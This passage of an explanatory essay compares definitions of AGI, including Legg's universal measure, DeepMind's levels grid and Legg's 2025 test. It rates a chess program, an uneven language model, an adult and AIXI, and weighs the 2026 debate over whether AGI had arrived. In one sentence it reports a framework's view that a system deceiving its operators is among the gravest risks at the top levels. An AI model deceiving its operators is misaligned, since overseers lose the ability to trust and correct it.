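The table shows how these differences affect the likely verdicts on a superhuman chess program (Stockfish), a language model that excels at mathematics but fails at simple tasks, an ordinary adult, and AIXI. The 2023 paper classifies Stockfish, and the other verdicts follow from the definitions.

| Definition | Chess program | Uneven language model | Ordinary adult | AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
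| Universal measure | Very low | Unknown | Unknown | Highest possible |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, but narrow | Emerging or Competent AGI | Depends on the list of tasks | Below Emerging at first |
| Minimal AGI | Fails | Fails | Should pass, but might not | Fails at first |
| Full AGI | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails at first |
| Cognitive profile | Near the bottom on most faculties | High peaks and deep gaps | Near the middle | Strong learner with no knowledge |
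| DeepMind Institute | Fails | Fails | Depends on whose brain counts | Fails at first |
| Hassabis | Fails | Fails | Fails on original science | Fails at first |

The chess program isn't AGI under either definition, though only Morris and colleagues' scale rates how well it plays. The definitions give different answers for a language model that matches skilled adults on most tasks but can't count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. It is a Competent AGI on the 2023 grid, but that one failure disqualifies it under Legg's 2025 test.

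This failure would barely lower a model's score on Legg's 2008 formula. Counting lines is easy for a person, but a program that draws diagrams and asks questions about them is fairly long, so the task gets little weight. If the program took 300 bits, the weight would be 1 divided by a number with 91 digits. Being unable to keep learning would lower the score much more, because the system would lose reward in any environment that lasts longer than its memory. It is therefore the one weakness of today's models that matters under both the old and the new definitions.

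Ordinary adults could fail tests that use people as the standard. Most adults have never learned to write code or read a balance sheet. If the 2023 list consisted mainly of such tasks, they would fall below the median of skilled adults on most of it and wouldn't count as Competent. Legg's test has a similar problem. Suppose that 95% of adults can do each of 100 tasks. If success on each task were independent, only about 0.6% of adults could do all 100. Abilities are correlated, so more would pass, but Legg wants thousands of tasks. He would have to choose tasks that nearly everyone can do, or allow a few mistakes, to maintain the standard he says he wants.

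AIXI's standing drops the most, because it gets the highest possible score on the 2008 measure but starts with no knowledge of language or the world, so it would at first fail any human exam. It would also have no incentive to answer unless the examiners rewarded it. With enough rewarded experience it might pass every exam, but a bad choice of reference machine could still leave it following a foolish rule forever.

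### Why people became the yardstick

An AI company needs a measure it can use. Morris and colleagues dismissed consciousness as a criterion because nobody agrees on how to test for it, and by the same standard they could hardly have adopted a score that nobody can calculate. A laboratory could not have recognised human-level AI with a test like Legg and Veness's either, because people had done no better than a simple program on a similar test.

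Governments also need a measure that relates to what they worry about. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with mass job losses, because a system that outperforms 90% of skilled workers can replace many of them. They expect the most extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators, at the two highest levels. A minister can use these levels much more easily than a sum over all computable environments, but they are still only a rough guide to a technology's effects. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that generality alone doesn't transform a society, because the technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions.

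Legg told Fry that he thinks of AGI as a point in history, when machines belong in a similar category to human intelligence. Only a comparison with people can mark that point. In 2008 he mocked the idea of tying intelligence to humans, but he doesn't have to take that back. He can define intelligence with the universal measure and use human ability to mark one milestone as machines become more intelligent.

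The first drawback of the change is that a standard based on human performance can shift. Morris and colleagues list the loss of human skills as a risk of relying on AI. If adults became worse at arithmetic because machines did it for them, the median would fall and an unchanged machine could rise a level. Legg had wanted an absolute scale to avoid this.

The new scales also give the same top rating to any two systems that outperform every human, even if one is far ahead of the other. The 2008 formula could in principle rank such systems, which a company that expects superintelligence will need to do. Burnell and colleagues admit that their set of faculties leaves out abilities humans don't have, such as sensing with laser pulses (LiDAR), which some AI systems already do.

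Skills a system has already acquired can also be misleading evidence of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, and that skill doesn't imply general reasoning ability. Chollet's definition of intelligence descends from Legg and Hutter's, according to the 2025 survey. Burnell and colleagues address Chollet's concern with unseen tasks and a separate score for learning. This helps, but a system could still do well on nine of the ten faculties by having practised similar tasks.

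These losses are smaller than they look, because the universal scale was never as absolute as Legg had hoped. A suitable choice of reference machine can give almost any agent a high score.

### Had AGI arrived by autumn 2026?

Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently said otherwise, according to CNA. In the Institute's launch essay, its directors argued against the executives' view because today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they "expect those gaps to be closed soon".

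Under Legg's definition, that settles the matter, however good the systems are at anything else. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. A system that matched typical people on 95 out of 100 cognitive tasks and did most paid work better than they do would be AGI under OpenAI's charter and Google's wording of April 2025, but not under Legg's test, the Institute's definition or Hassabis's standard. People could therefore agree on all the facts about such a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

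In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and similar models were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied that generality isn't enough if the system is unreliable, and rated the same models as Emerging AGI.

Legg had set out his strict test by December 2025, nine months before he called rivals' claims to have reached AGI premature, so he didn't invent it to answer them. He also thought little of the argument over when AGI would arrive. He told Fry that people who gave him very different forecasts often turned out to be using different definitions, and that he sometimes agreed with what they expected to happen. He guessed that the argument would fade once machines could do so much that everybody called them AGI.

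### Hidden value judgements

Some critics object that no definition of intelligence is neutral. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Attard-Frost's description of intelligence, human or artificial, as "value-dependent cognitive performance". On this view, people who measure intelligence influence the result by choosing what to measure.

The human standard involves such choices. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value, but people value different things. They and Legg leave out physical work, so a machine could be AGI without being able to fix a pipe, which Legg expects to remain beyond robots for some time. The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Burnell and colleagues would use adults who have finished secondary school, while Hendrycks and others propose a well-educated adult, which is a higher bar. Including people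 who left school earlier would probably lower the median on some faculties and make the same machine look better.

The objection also applies to the 2008 measure. Legg chose to prefer simple environments, to treat success as reward and to count programs in one language rather than another. The choice of language alone can reverse a ranking, even though the measure looks neutral because none of these choices explicitly involves people.

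A defender can answer that every measurement requires choices and that this doesn't make it worthless. But the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of a temperature scale, because changing the tasks can put a different AI system on top, while changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes a cold day warmer than a hot one. The better defence is to make the choices in public. Morris and colleagues say they held back from writing a benchmark partly because people from many organisations and disciplines should have a say in it. A teacher or a nurse can argue about whether a task belongs on the list, whereas very few people could argue about a reference machine.
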